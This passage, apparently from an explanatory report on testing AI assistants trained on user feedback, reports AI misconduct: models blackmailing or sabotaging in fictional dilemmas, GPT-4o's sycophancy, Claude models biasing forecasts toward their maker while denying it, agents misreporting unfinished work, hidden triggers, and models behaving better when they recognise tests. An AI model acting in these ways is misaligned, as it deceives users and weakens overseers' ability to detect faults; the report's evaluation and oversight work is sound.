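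None of the three accounts predicts that a model will simply adopt the reward as its goal. The character account has the most direct experimental support, but much of that support comes from explaining results that were already known. It would be more convincing if researchers predicted, before training an assistant, which of its rewarded habits would spread and where. The other two accounts are reasons to test more than the character. Turner's suggests searching the training record for behaviour that earned reward by accident, and Yudkowsky and Soares's suggests repeating the tests whenever the assistant gets new powers, such as access to a bank account.

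### How far alignment training carries over

A developer who finds the wrong goal can train against it, but the correction may not reach situations that the new training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time. The researchers mainly blame its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough for chatbots, but the good conduct didn't fully carry over when the model worked as an agent. The maker of a personal assistant therefore can't rely on tests in which the same model only chats.

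They then trained the model on different kinds of example:

| Extra training | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| The same, with its reasons for declining | 3% |
| An AI advising users who face a dilemma themselves | Close to zero |

The advice examples worked best, even though they were the least like the test and used 28 times less text than the largest set of near-copies. They also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Their quality mattered a great deal, since misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution.

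Training on near-copies of the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because the developer loses a way to detect the fault while much of it remains. For example, if a booking assistant hides failed bookings, training it on hundreds of failed hotel bookings may produce a perfect score on hotels while the assistant still hides failed refunds.

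They also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on documents about AIs that choose badly. After reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, the two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but scored about the same in realistic chats and agent tasks. On a few tests, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better.

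The two results show that a developer can't rely on wholesome stories alone. They don't directly contradict each other, since OpenAI used a single set of fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training.

Fixes for well-understood faults look more promising. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misconduct, and that the team didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This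 second limitation matters for an assistant whose maker keeps retraining it on user feedback, because the retraining could undo the gains.

In December 2026, seven months after the work on ethical dilemmas, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits poorly with the character account, which Lindsey helped to write, because a change of character should affect behaviour in every context. This may be partly because good behaviour has to meet a stricter standard. Evans told Qureshi that the effects of narrow ethical training would probably spread too, but that developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour, extremely reliably, while almost any kind of bad behaviour counts as a failure.

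### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had extensive tests, but on 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had learned to please users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

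OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

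Two changes to the reward can each pass a test alone but fail it together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, and two new signals each score it 0.5 higher. With one new signal weighted 0.2 and the main reward weighted 0.8, the candid answer scores higher by $0.8\times0.3-0.2\times0.5=0.14$. With both new signals, each weighted 0.2, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher by $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.3=0.02$.

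Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable numbers despite its testers' unease, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

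The live comparison could hardly have exposed the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it, just as it would on the new reward signal.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes to its process:

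- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even if live comparisons look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight, and some updates first go to volunteers.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

These changes address the actual failure, though OpenAI didn't specify how much sycophancy would stop a release. Its account also doesn't establish what the model had learned. The model flattered users and also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which fits a change of character, but users may have rewarded each behaviour separately.

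### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models do better on some simple tests of undue influence. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models often ignore hints planted in a question, which earlier models tended to follow without admitting it. But in one of the paper's experiments, where a model's numerical estimate decided whether the user or the user's friend would choose a charity, Claude models still gave estimates that favoured the user.

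The larger risk may come from what surrounds the model. In the memory study described earlier, stored notes made models far more likely to adopt a user's mistaken moral views. A good score on a sycophancy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will behave with a year of notes about its user. The tests need to include the memory, tools and instructions the finished product will have.

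### When the maker's interests affect the answer

An assistant can also favour the company that built it. The best-known example also comes from Betley and colleagues, who asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Before asking, the user mentioned considering an investment in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The choice of company shouldn't affect the forecast, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when it was Anthropic, which makes them. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google, its maker.

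The models may have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects, which some of their written reasoning did discuss. A second experiment largely rules out this explanation. The user quoted a tweet arguing that language models won't lead to human-level AI, with a company tagged at the end, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were again more optimistic when the tagged company was Anthropic.

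No single forecast can be shown to be biased, so the researchers estimated the share of answers that had shifted:

$$p_{\text{biased}}=\frac{p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{other}}}{1-p_{\text{other}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the share of answers that favour the company when it is the model's maker, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share when it isn't. For the bubble question, an answer counted as favourable if it fell below the median forecast for the other companies, so $p_{\text{other}}$ is about 50%. If 60% of the forecasts that mentioned the maker fell below that median, the estimated share that had shifted would be 20%.

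They also checked whether the models disclosed the bias. On the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the forecast. In another experiment, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and insisted that it was ignoring the bet, but kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million.

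Bias can also affect which facts a model presents. In a third experiment, a user had to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the new offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. This selection biases the advice even if every citation is accurate. An assistant could bias a user's choice of hotel in the same way when it picks three to show them.

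The biases towards the maker were small, and the researchers had developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the companies. A model that doesn't show the bias may also lack the preference, and might be no more honest about preferences it does have. In an exploratory experiment, the one closest to an assistant's work, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. None of these findings depend on users' feedback, so a developer who looks only for effects that come from training on user behaviour would miss this kind of bias.

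### A test plan

The evidence so far suggests four kinds of test, which a developer should run on the finished assistant.

| Test | Set-up | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Matched users | Two invented users make the same request, and their mail and memory files differ in one trait | The advice differs in a way that the trait doesn't justify |
| Conflicts | The option that is best for the user earns less reward | The assistant picks the option with more reward |
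| Later judgement | Users rate the errand again after the trip, the bill or the deadline for returns | Ratings fall once they know the outcome |
| Measures kept out of training | Staff repeat price searches and check bookings at the source | The reward rises while these measures get worse |

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) raises one question about any model that matched users are the most direct way to answer, which is whether it treats a user differently once it infers something about their identity, and along what axis. The wealth-steering study used this design. The trait should appear as it would in real life, so a tester should put a pension statement in the inbox instead of writing "this user is rich" in the prompt. Some differences in treatment are fine, since a man travelling with a baby needs a different room, so the developer should decide before the test which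 traits may affect which choices.

A model's answers vary, so each pair of users has to make the request many times. If a bias raises the share of answers recommending the maker's own service from 50% to 60%, a tester needs about 390 answers from each user to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance.

To find situations where the goals conflict, the tester can start with those in the table of learned goals and add others based on known faults in the reward. If non-refundable rooms earn more reward because people seldom cancel them, half the test errands should involve a user whose plans may change. If users give bad ratings when a booking fails, the tester should make the booking tool fail in some of the tests and check whether the assistant reports the failure.

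Later judgements should be compared with a record of what the user wanted at the start. Without one, an assistant that has changed her preferences will get good ratings based on her new preferences. The follow-up should also tell her what she couldn't have known, such as the price of the cheapest equivalent room.

A measure kept out of the reward can still become unreliable if the developer uses it to choose among versions. After fifty releases selected for low prices on the same hundred test errands, the assistant may be good at little besides those errands. The developer can avoid this by holding back some errands for a final check and replacing them regularly.

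The checker should also look at records, not the assistant's report. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the agents had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating. If the task is to book a hotel, the simplest safeguard is to ask the hotel whether the booking exists.

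Finally, someone has to decide in advance which results will stop a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts in April 2025, but the company had no rule for weighing them against good test results. A simple rule could be to delay any version that gives vulnerable users worse advice than their matched counterparts, however much the average rating has improved.

### How many conversations to check

Harm to a small group is easy to miss in a random sample. As the experiment with simulated users showed, a chatbot can learn to mistreat a vulnerable 2% and behave properly with everyone else. If half of the conversations with those users go wrong, 1% of all conversations are bad. The probability that a random sample of $n$ conversations contains none of them is

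$$(1-0.01)^n.$$

For $n=100$ this is 0.37, so a tester who reads 100 conversations will find nothing wrong 37% of the time. The tester needs to read 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

Even that number is enough only if the reader recognises every bad conversation, which is difficult when the harm is a false confirmation or a missing warning. Readers who catch only 60% of the bad conversations need to read 498 in total. The conversations must also come from different people. If 30 users supply ten each, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 is vulnerable, in which case reading all 300 won't help.

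Targeted sampling is far more efficient because it concentrates on the people most likely to have things go wrong. Suppose a rough screen flags 5% of users and catches 80% of the vulnerable ones. About a third of the flagged users would then be vulnerable, and 16% of their conversations would be bad.

| Who is in the sample | Conversations that are bad | Number needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
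|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 299 |
| Users flagged by the screen | 16% | 18 |
| Vulnerable users only | 50% | 5 |

With simulated users, the tester can write vulnerable users directly instead of screening for them. A targeted sample of vulnerable users shows how badly they fare but not how common they are, so the developer still needs a random sample of all users to estimate the overall harm. One bad conversation may be an accident, so the tester has to compare vulnerable users with matched users who aren't vulnerable to show that the assistant treats the two groups differently.

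The main weakness of targeted testing is that testers find only the problems they think to look for. Evans told Qureshi about a model that his team trained on recipes, in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained a harmful ingredient. The model usually seemed normal. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. Few testers would think to try that question. An assistant trained on user behaviour could have equally odd triggers, such as a mention of divorce or a message sent late on a Friday. The developer should therefore keep part of the sample random, and also search the training record for topics where the reward was unusually high but independent measures were not.

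### Models that recognise tests

These numbers hold only if the assistant behaves the same way in a test as with a real user. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, the share of bad conversations in testing falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the tester needs 1,497 conversations instead of 299. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of test conversations will reveal the bad behaviour.

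There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Betley and colleagues added a note to the giraffe question and similar ones telling the models they were being evaluated, bias fell on average. It is harder to establish how often models recognise a test without a note. In the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 on these questions, signs of recognition appeared only about 5% of the time, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and they corroborated these findings with other methods.

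Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An assistant is less likely to recognize a test built from real work. For one of its deception tests, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, with identifying details removed, and has the model write the last reply again. The maker of a personal assistant could similarly rerun past errands, if the users agree, and send the payments and messages to copies of the real services. Invented users also need inboxes as cluttered as real ones, because an inbox with only three emails, all about money, is obviously part of a test.

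The tester can also measure how recognising a test affects the assistant's behaviour by running the same errands with and without a line announcing a test. If the assistant behaves better with the announcement, its good results in other tests may partly come from recognising that it was being tested. If the announcement makes no difference, that is only mildly reassuring, because the assistant may have recognised both versions as tests.

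The most useful comparison is between test results and users' results after release. Suppose the assistant overpays by an average of $2 a night on test bookings, but the weekly price searches show that it overpays by $11 for real users. Either the test errands are easier than real ones or the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test. In both cases, the developer should rely on the $11 figure.
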